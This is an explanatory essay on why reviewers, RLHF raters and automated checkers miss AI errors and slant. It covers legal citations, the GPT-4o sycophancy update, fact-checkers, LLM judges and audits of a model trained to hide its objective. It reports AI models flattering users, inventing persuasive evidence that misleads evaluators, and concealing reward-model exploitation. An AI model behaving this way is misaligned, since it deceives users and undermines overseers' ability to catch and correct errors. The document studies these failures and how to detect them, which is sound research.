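Lawyers fail to catch false citations even when doing so would help them win. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, a lawyer had copied citations from an earlier brief without checking them. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) notes that the appeal court also criticised the other side for not catching the errors. Courts have some ways to encourage checking. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a court that ordered payment for an opponent's work on false citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that judges in at least two other cases refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had missed false citations.

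Judges can also fail as a last check. Bloomberg Government reports that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee publicly criticised two federal judges for faulty rulings involving AI.

Someone eventually found all of these errors, so the list can't show what share of errors reviewers miss. It also favours errors that are easy to prove. Verma (2026) points out in *Is this Citation on Point?* that a database search catches most invented cases, but a real case that does not support the lawyer's claim is harder to detect. Liu and colleagues' classification includes other errors that are harder to detect, such as a quotation with a word or two changed and a reference to the wrong page.

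A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave an example of an error that is harder to catch. Someone asks a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case on one side. The case exists but does not say what the tool claims, and only someone who reads it will find that out.

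Slant is even harder to prove, because a brief can summarise ten real cases correctly and leave out the three that went the other way. In an adversarial hearing, the opposing lawyer has the knowledge and the motive to find those three cases, and may well cite them. A patient who receives a one-sided account of a treatment has no opponent to point out what it omits.

### Published news

Errors in AI text get into print even at newspapers, which have editors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 published articles that a detection program had labelled AI-written and 100 that it had labelled human-written. It found at least one made-up claim in 41% of the articles labelled AI-written and 5% of those labelled human-written. Typical errors were fabricated quotes, incorrect statistics and misdated events.

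The fact that these articles were published does not mean an editor read them and missed the errors. A newspaper that prints machine-written articles may also have cut back on editing, which would explain some of the gap. Readers have little warning, since the newspapers rarely disclosed their use of AI.

### Who catches an error

Editors struggle to recognise a fabricated quote that sounds like something the person would say, but the person quoted can recognise it at once. An opposing lawyer reading a brief has a similar advantage in spotting errors over a busy colleague of the brief's author, and it has little to do with reading more carefully.

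| Who might catch the error | What they know without the draft | How they can check | Why they would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing lawyer | The law on the dispute | Search for the case, then read it | A false citation helps their client |
| Judge or clerk | The law their court applies | The same | The ruling may depend on it |
| Person quoted | What they said | Read the article | Their words and reputation |
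| Specialist reader | What a sound answer would contain | Compare the draft with their own judgement | Professional duty, or something that looks odd |
| Reference lookup | Which cases or papers exist | Match each reference to a database | Someone has set it to run on every draft |

Independent knowledge, an easy way to check, and a reason to look all help professionals catch errors, and one of these can be enough. A lookup program doesn't understand the law, but it checks every reference because doing so takes almost no effort. People who are misquoted don't need a database, because they know what they said. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study, by contrast, surely knew that a child with signs of ketoacidosis needs urgent care, and could have reread the patient's message in seconds. They seem to have lacked a reason to look, since most drafts were fine. The lawyers who missed the fakes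 in *Dec v. Mullin* had a strong reason to look and an easy way to check, so even having both doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught.

The effort of checking matters most when the person who made the error leaves it to others. Liu and colleagues describe how the work then passes to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. People who represent themselves are less able to check, because they often have no access to commercial legal databases and may not know that AI can invent a case. Lawyers who filed false citations have blamed a lack of time, though the search would have been quick. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, found that solo practices and small firms made up 90% of the firms involved in 114 such cases in America. Small firms may have fewer people to check a draft, or large ones may be better at fixing errors before a judge writes about them.

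Opponents are less reliable judges of slant than of invented citations. They have strong reason to look for slant, but research on hostile media shows that partisans also see bias in balanced text. A court can search for a case that an opposing lawyer says does not exist, but if she says a summary is one-sided, the court has to read what was left out and decide whether it mattered.

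## What happens when models are trained on the judgement of people who miss errors

Before a doctor or a lawyer reads an AI draft, raters have already influenced how the model writes. They compare two answers to the same request and say which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores each answer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, but it learned from people who miss errors, so it will probably miss many of the same ones.

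### Errors that raters overlook

Suppose a model makes two kinds of error, each in 5% of its answers and never both in the same answer. Raters catch 90% of the first kind, such as giving the name of a dead pope, and 10% of the second, such as leaving out that researchers had studied only 29 of 219 disasters. Suppose also that training removes errors in proportion to how often raters catch them.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
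|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an easy error | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Answers with a hard error | 5% | 4.5% | 4.05% |
| Answers with any error | 10% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Share of errors that raters would catch | 50% | 18% | 11% |
| Answers with an error that raters would miss | 5% | 4.1% | 3.65% |

After one round of training, the model makes half as many errors, but raters would catch only 18% of those that remain. Users are still better off, because fewer answers contain an error they would miss. However, the developer will overestimate the progress, because the share of answers in which raters report an error would fall by 82%, from 5% to 0.9%, while the true error rate falls by only 50%.

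The example depends on several assumptions. Training might remove more errors than the catch rates imply. For instance, a model penalised for obvious mistakes might learn to stick closer to its sources and so make fewer hidden ones too. The catch rates might also change, since raters who see fewer errors may become less watchful. The least safe assumption is that an error raters overlook has no effect on their ratings. An error can make an answer more attractive, as when a model states a guess confidently, and training may then make that error more common.

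### Errors that raters like

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes an unwanted trait more common. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The trait becomes more common if this multiplier is larger, on average, for answers with the trait than for answers without it, whether or not any rater noticed the trait.

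Researchers tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with a user's false belief. For each of a set of factual questions that included a wrong guess from the user, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several new answers made agreement more common, and picking from more answers increased it further. On the other questions, the same procedure made agreement rarer. Training on such scores would therefore correct some misconceptions and reinforce others.

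Raters may reward agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues expect that, if the second reason matters, models trained on ratings by the people who asked the questions will flatter more, though they haven't tested this. In 2023, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* had already reported that people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing answer that matched the user's view over a correct one. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) attribute the general problem to the fact that ratings record which answer is better but not why.

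### Testing the effect on human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues were the first to test directly whether ordinary training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

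For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on the public's preferences between chatbots and the other on people's judgements of arguments like these. For the programs, they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

The researchers then recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the answers to questions, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The first group had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story, while the second had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after training.

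| Task and reward | Change in approval of all answers | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, public preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed, but the evaluators became worse at telling right from wrong. If they had simply become readier to approve everything, they would also have approved more of the right answers. If accuracy stayed the same and about half of the answers to questions were right, the first two columns imply that approval of right answers rose by about 2 points in the first row and fell by about 10 in the second. Approval of correct programs did not change. The evaluators did not get worse because they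 tried less. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

The evaluators' comments suggest that training made the model's arguments consistent and its invented evidence more persuasive. Before training, it might defend one answer and end up arguing for the other, or invent evidence that had little to do with the question. After training, one evaluator cited statistics the model had made up as the reason for agreeing with it. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One faulty program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

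This is worse than the selection example, where training at least reduced the number of errors that people would miss. Here the number of errors stayed about the same, and people approved more of them.

### How realistic was the training?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the question task. The reward models never saw the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The language model saw fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore had no way to learn which answers were correct, though it could learn to sound right. When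 they ran the original setup themselves, the language model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training that used public preferences, this time using a newer model and giving both programs the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld and shortened the story as in the original setup, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement.

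Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read long sources. That is a reasonable defence of withholding the story, though their own evaluators could at least search it. It is a weaker defence of giving the language model a shortened text, because a model that receives only a small part of a story can only guess at the rest.

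The criticism also has limits. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with people. In the programming task, the training cut short roughly a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The original experiment is therefore good evidence that people approve more wrong answers when a model trains on a reward that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it tells us little about the size of the effect when the reward contains some information about the truth. The repaired version may well have followed the selection example, with fewer errors that are harder to spot, but nobody asked evaluators to judge its answers. Even if approval of wrong answers had risen from 46.7%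 to 70.2%, as in the original, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72% the number of wrong answers that people approved would have fallen from about 24 to about 20 in every 100 answers.

In a later experiment, reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave the top mark to more than 80% of answers after RLHF, a large increase. Such ratings can hide changes in wording. On one of the benchmarks, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

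### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model flatter users, encourage their doubts and anger, and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

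Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating replies to their own requests, and Shapira and colleagues expect this kind of rating to produce the most flattery. However, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and did not report what happens when it removes the changes one by one. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a slant can get through a company's checks than that the thumb ratings caused the slant.

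Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update.

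Users soon complained that ChatGPT agreed with them even where it should have pushed back, according to MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one person who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response to its monitoring and users' feedback. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

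The company then said it would block releases over problems such as flattery and made-up content, even when user trials look good. It promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. It also planned to weight feedback towards users' long-term satisfaction.

### Why comparisons of single answers did not reveal it

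A user comparing two replies to a business plan has no reason to object to the warmer one, because the plan may deserve the praise. The model's fault is praising nearly every plan, which the user can't see from a single pair of replies.

A weak preference among raters can produce a large change in a model's behaviour. Reward models usually assume that the odds of a rater preferring one answer to another are e^(difference in score). In a hypothetical example, raters prefer the warmer of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, so the difference in score is 0.2, the natural logarithm of 55 ÷ 45. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, training with a β of 10 would then multiply the odds of a warm reply by e², or about 7.4. A model that wrote warm replies 20% of the time before training would write them 65% of the time afterwards.

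The A/B test covered many conversations, but it measured whether people liked the replies, so it counted flattery that pleased them as a success. A better test would have given the model many false claims and weak plans and counted how often it agreed with them. The expert testers came closest to noticing the change, probably because they talked to the model at length and knew how earlier versions behaved.

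Ordinary users had that advantage too. The change was large and sudden, they remembered how the model used to respond, and they could compare conversations with one another. If OpenAI had spread the same change over a year of small updates, people might have taken much longer to notice.

### Rewards that do not rely on ordinary raters

Developers can reward some answers for being correct rather than seeming correct. Wen and colleagues tried this with the same two tasks, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often than after the original training. But the arguments for the answers were generally unconvincing, because the reward didn't depend on them.

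A checkable reward can still miss errors, because it covers only what it checks. The two simplest tests in the main experiment were also objective, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Much ordinary writing has no complete set of tests. A program can check whether a summary of Tarnford's bus trial gives the right cost, but someone has to decide whether the summary should also have mentioned the overspend.

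Expert raters would catch more of the hard errors. If they caught 60% of them in the selection example instead of 10%, one round of training would leave errors in 2.5% of answers instead of 5%. Ordinary users would still catch only about a quarter of the remaining errors, because most would be hard ones. Wen and colleagues point out that experts who take as long as they need are too expensive for large-scale training. Under ordinary conditions, experts miss many errors, as the BMJ's peer reviewers and the doctors who edited AI drafts did. Experts' concerns can also be overridden, as when OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to its testers' vague unease.

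Language models can grade far more answers than experts can, and developers can give them written rules to follow. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, which need not reproduce human raters' preference for agreement. However, a grading model may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting points whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. This requires a program that recognises agreement, which they warn is often implicit or conveyed through a selective choice of facts. If the program misses such agreement, training will reduce open flattery but not these subtler forms.

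## What automated checks catch and miss

Checking AI text by hand is slow and expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had professionals check claims from AI answers against web pages. Each claim cost about $7.50 to check, and the average answer contained 11 claims. A program can check every answer for a small fraction of that. What it misses depends on what it compares the answer with, which may be the same model's other answers, a source document, examples of biased sentences, or another model's judgement.

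### Asking the model again

A language model's answers usually vary from one attempt to the next, and consistency checks use this variation to find errors. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposed an early version. The model answers the same request 20 more times, and a program tests how well each sentence of the original answer agrees with the new answers, for instance by asking a language model whether they support it. If few of the new answers support a sentence, the model probably made it up. A model trained on many texts about Lionel Messi will call him a footballer every time, but it may give an obscure John Smith a different profession in each answer.

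Two answers can use different words and mean the same, however. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning. Their program samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as a language model judges it. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

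SE = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and Σ adds up the results for all the groups. Farquhar and colleagues' main version also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simply counting answers worked about as well. Suppose someone asks how many members NATO has. The right answer is 32.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
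| "32" ten times | 0 | Passes |
| "30" ten times | 0 | Passes |
| "32" five times, "31" three times, "30" twice | 1.49 | Flagged, if the threshold is 1 |
| Ten different numbers | 3.32 | Flagged |

The program compares the answers only with each other, so ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical right ones. A model trained mostly on older text could easily output 30 every time.

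Farquhar and colleagues built the check to catch "confabulations", errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and they write that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, its average AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5. An entropy measure based only on exact wording, not meaning, scored 0.69. The check also raises false alarms. In one example, the model sometimes gave the full date a television service began and sometimes only the year, and the check counted these as different answers.

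The blind spot matters more when more errors repeat. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) asked a small Llama model each question ten times and found that about 12% of its errors were identical every time. At least that share of errors would pass the check, since wrong answers that differ in wording but not in meaning also have an entropy of zero.

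In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared repeated errors with varying ones, counting an error as repeated if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. The low score on repeated errors is nearly true by definition, because an error that never varies can't produce high entropy. Other methods also did worse on repeated errors, which is more informative. When the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true, the AUC was 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on repeated ones.

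Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. If that pattern holds for newer models, consistency checks will catch a shrinking share of errors, as raters do in the training example with easy and hard errors.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models give many wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct information. This resembles the Moses illusion in people.

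Some researchers are trying to make repeated errors easier to detect. Li and colleagues trained models to phrase their answers in more varied ways, hoping that wrong answers would then vary in meaning too. The AUC of semantic entropy rose from 0.73 to 0.84 for one model's answers to trivia questions, but gains in other tests were often smaller. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, add a little random noise to the model's internal representation of the question and measure how much this changes the adjustments that training would make to the model. They expect a larger change for memorised errors than for well-supported facts, and report that their method beats consistency checks. But it requires access to the model's inner workings, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

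Consistency checks are even less useful for detecting slant. If a model's answers favor the same side every time, their entropy is low, so the check would rate them as reliable.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

A source check can catch an error no matter how often the model repeats it, because the program tests whether a document supports the claim. The main public test of these programs is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. Programs are scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch, so guessing scores 50%.

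The best average among published systems in mid-November 2026 was 79.45%, according to Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*. They report 79.51% for their own company's product, which combines several models, but the difference is far too small to separate the two. (A company's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, though they fixed the system before the test began and released its verdict on every claim.)

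A checker that averages near 80% can still miss many unsupported claims. Two of the models in the product, tested alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7 and a positive threshold (c) of about 0.4, which means that these models, like most human readers, tend to accept a claim rather than flag it. If one claim in ten is unsupported, then out of 1,000 claims such a checker would catch 67 unsupported ones, miss 33, and wrongly flag 99 supported ones, so three in five of its warnings would be false alarms.

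Performance also varies a lot with the type of text. On summaries of full-length news articles, the six published systems with the highest averages scored 64% to 68%, and Hobbs and Hinson's product scored 76%. On the ExpertQA dataset, all seven systems scored between 59% and 61%, little better than guessing. Such similar low scores may mean that the claims are unusually hard or that some of the human labels are wrong.

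When there is no source document, the program has to find evidence itself. Niwa and colleagues tested six language models on this task. They collected answers from 11 models to 85 questions about misleading stories that circulated on Japanese social media, then split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three annotators judged each claim using pages from a list of approved sites, such as government departments and newspapers.

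All six models were worse at checking claims that directly answered the question than at checking supplementary ones. Errors in direct answers, such as a false statement that ambulances in Japan charge a fee, matter more than errors in supplementary claims. An overall score would hide this weakness because only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly. The models also did worse when they had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when they had to choose the source themselves.

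The available evidence is often insufficient to judge a claim. The annotators couldn't confirm or refute 29% of the claims from the pages they had. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) found a similar share on a much larger scale in *LLMPEDIA*. They had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up, then compared a sample of the claims with Wikipedia and selected web pages. In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, was insufficient for 30.5%, and contradicted only about 1%. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 1% to almost 32%. A checker that reports only contradictions would make these articles look nearly perfect, while one that flags everything it can't confirm would make the real errors hard to find among claims that are true but obscure.

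Source checks miss most slant because they split a text into separate claims before checking it. Niwa and colleagues' program reduces each sentence to single claims that someone could verify without the rest of the answer. The slanted summary of Tarnford's free buses would become a list of true claims, such as "Car traffic in the centre fell". Splitting the text removes the order of the claims, the space each gets, and the effect of putting two of them side by side. It may also remove loaded words. In the phrase "this £1.8 million investment", the program can confirm the cost without questioning the word "investment". Opinions also go unchecked, because the annotators marked them as impossible to evaluate. The program misses omissions and slanted sources too, since it checks only the claims that a text makes, and only against the source it is given.

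### Classifiers for biased wording

Other programs look for loaded words directly. Researchers train a classifier on sentences that people have marked as biased or neutral, and the classifier then labels new sentences. BABE, a widely used dataset that Spinde, Plank and colleagues introduced in 2021, contains 3,700 sentences from news articles, labeled by trained annotators.

Even trained annotators often disagreed about which sentences were biased. Their agreement was about 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two annotators who judged the accuracy of sentences for SelfCheckGPT reached 0.75 on a similar scale. The best classifier in the original BABE research had an F1 score of about 0.80. This score balances the share of biased sentences the classifier finds against the share of its warnings that are right. A warning counts as right if it matches the annotators' combined label, so a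 high score means the classifier has learned these annotators' idea of neutral wording.

Such a classifier might flag "investment" in the Tarnford summary. It would probably miss the sentence about passengers, which is neutral in tone and slanted only because the residents' survey is missing. Since the classifier reads one sentence at a time, it also can't detect that a model writes "claimed" for one party and "stated" for the other.

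### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is the obvious tool for measuring slant because it can read a whole text and answer almost any question about it, including whether it is fair. Both the Princeton researchers who studied ChatGPT's memory and Phan and colleagues used one. However, LLM judges may not measure what people would call slant. Andrew Hall reported that their ratings often differ from Americans' ratings. The ratings can also change a good deal with the choice of judge and the instructions it receives.

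Researchers sometimes rely on a single model to judge neutrality. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues, 2026), five models summarised 100 debates in the US Congress, and a larger model rated the summaries for neutrality from 1 to 5. Summaries written without a request for slant averaged 4.24. The researchers also asked for strongly slanted summaries, then had the models criticise and rewrite them. With the most successful version of this method, the rewritten summaries averaged 4.56.

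The judge therefore rated the repaired summaries as more neutral than summaries written without any instruction to slant them. The repaired summaries may well have been more neutral, since the models had received detailed advice on neutrality. Or the rewriting may have added cautious phrases that a judge rewards but a human reader would find empty. The scores can't show which explanation is right, and Panchagnula and colleagues leave a test with human experts to future work.

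The judge's scores for different qualities may also not be independent. When the researchers asked a small Llama model for a liberal slant, its summaries' neutrality score fell from 4.66 to 1.11, and their score for logical flow and readability fell from 4.01 to 1.83. The slanted summaries may have been badly written, but a one-sided summary can still be readable, so the slant itself may have lowered both scores.

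Judges also favour answers from models like themselves. Earlier research showed that they prefer their own output, so developers often use a different model as the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this removes the bias. In the study, 39 models answered 8,707 exam questions, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones.

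Across all nine AI judges tested, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy justified. For example, one judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model above a large Llama model, marking 71% of the Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of the Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, which has an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Using a judge from a different company reduces this bias only if its mistakes are also different.

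### When models make the same mistakes

To measure how similar two models are, researchers have to allow for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that could remain:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

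If the two models matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities each model gives to its options. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. In a dataset of 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually more options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different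 companies made them.

Suppose that a developer uses a second model as a checker, and the checker approves an answer if it would have given the same one. It will then miss an error only if it makes the same mistake:

share of errors missed = share of the first model's errors on which the checker is also wrong × share of those on which it gives the same wrong answer

| Checker also wrong on | Same wrong answer | Errors missed |
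|---|---|---|
| 20% of the errors | 33% | 7% |
| 20% | 60% | 12% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% |

The first row describes a checker that is right 80% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first model. The second row uses Kim and colleagues' average for agreement. In the third row, the checker also tends to fail on the same questions as the first model, which is likely, because some questions are harder for every model. This checker misses more than four times as many errors as the one in the first row, although their overall accuracy could be the same.

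Kim and colleagues saw the effect when they used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. Models less accurate than the judge got marks that were too high, because it accepted the errors they shared, while more accurate models got marks that were too low, because it marked right answers wrong when its own were wrong. A developer who uses today's model to grade a better successor may therefore underestimate the improvement.

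Tan and colleagues found more encouraging evidence. Among questions on which one Qwen model repeated the same wrong answer, a large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This doesn't contradict the 60%, because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the models had to pick from a few options. Tan and colleagues included questions that the Llama model got right or answered inconsistently, and both models wrote their answers freely. The 9.6% is therefore closer to the last column of the table, though a checker may also accept a wrong answer that it wouldn't have given itself.

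Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve their detector of repeated errors. They ran each answer through a second model and trained a small program on the activity inside both models. The detector's AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 for a small Llama model's answers to science questions. A larger second model from another family seemed to help most.

Adding more models has limits, however. Hobbs and Hinson's product combines three models from different companies. On a sample of 2,992 claims it scored 80.00%, compared with 79.63% for the strongest of the three alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The other two models may have added so little because all three make the same errors, but the product also counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree, which probably contributed. The product wrongly rejected fewer sound claims than the strongest model did, but it also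 caught fewer unsupported ones.

All this research on shared errors used questions with right answers, so it doesn't directly show what happens with slant. But Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey found that most models lean the same way on many political questions. A model with that lean, used as a judge, may well rate text that shares it as neutral, and a panel of such judges would agree with one another.

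### Examining the model and its training data

Developers can also look for the source of a slant in the model itself or in the data they trained it on. Paired prompts can show that a model treats two sides differently, but not why. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find the reason. They trained a model to give answers that reward models tend to score too highly, and to conceal this. Four teams then looked for anything concerning in its behaviour, without knowing what the researchers had trained it to do.

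Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. They could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data, which included documents describing the flaws it had learned to exploit. The fourth team could only send the model requests, as an ordinary user does, and did not find the objective. With only four teams, differences in skill could explain some of this result. All four teams also knew they were looking for a problem, which few users do.

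Reading the training data doesn't always reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to the preference and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way.

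A person or program that searched those lists for slanted statements would have found only numbers. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. Developers who train a model on text from another model with the same base would therefore have to test the finished model as well as the data.

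## What helps people catch errors and slant

Automated checks miss many errors and most slant, so people have to catch what gets through. Researchers have tried several ways to help them. Warnings tell readers to expect errors, highlighting shows which sentences to doubt, and links to sources make those doubts easier to check. Critics, which are language models that comment on another model's text, point out possible problems. An aid may help people notice errors and slant but leave them just as influenced by the text. If it does reduce that influence, it may do so by making people distrust sound text as well.

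### Warnings about errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease in pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour decided the diagnosis. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for 60 pictures. It was right on 50 and always wrong on one kind, such as pictures with 40% dark cells and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI, because Vicente and Matute had found in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) that people keep making a biased system's mistakes after they stop using it.

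In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used a general warning, without a figure, that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also had a group that worked without AI throughout.

| Experiment and group | Errors on pictures the AI got wrong | Errors on the same kind later, without the AI | Errors on the opposite kind, which the AI got right |
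|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% | 3% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| 3: no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% | 13% |

The warnings reduced copying in the first two experiments. In the third, the second experiment's warning made no reliable difference while people used the AI or afterwards. Vicente and Matute still conclude that it protected people once the AI was off, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. This is weak evidence because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Simply pooling the second and third experiments gives a fall from about 32% to 24% with the AI, and from 26% to 14% without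 it. A general warning therefore probably helps, but not reliably.

Vicente and Matute also recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. The group told that the AI was "20% wrong" made the fewest errors, but its results did not differ reliably from those of the group told that it was "80% correct", which is the same information.

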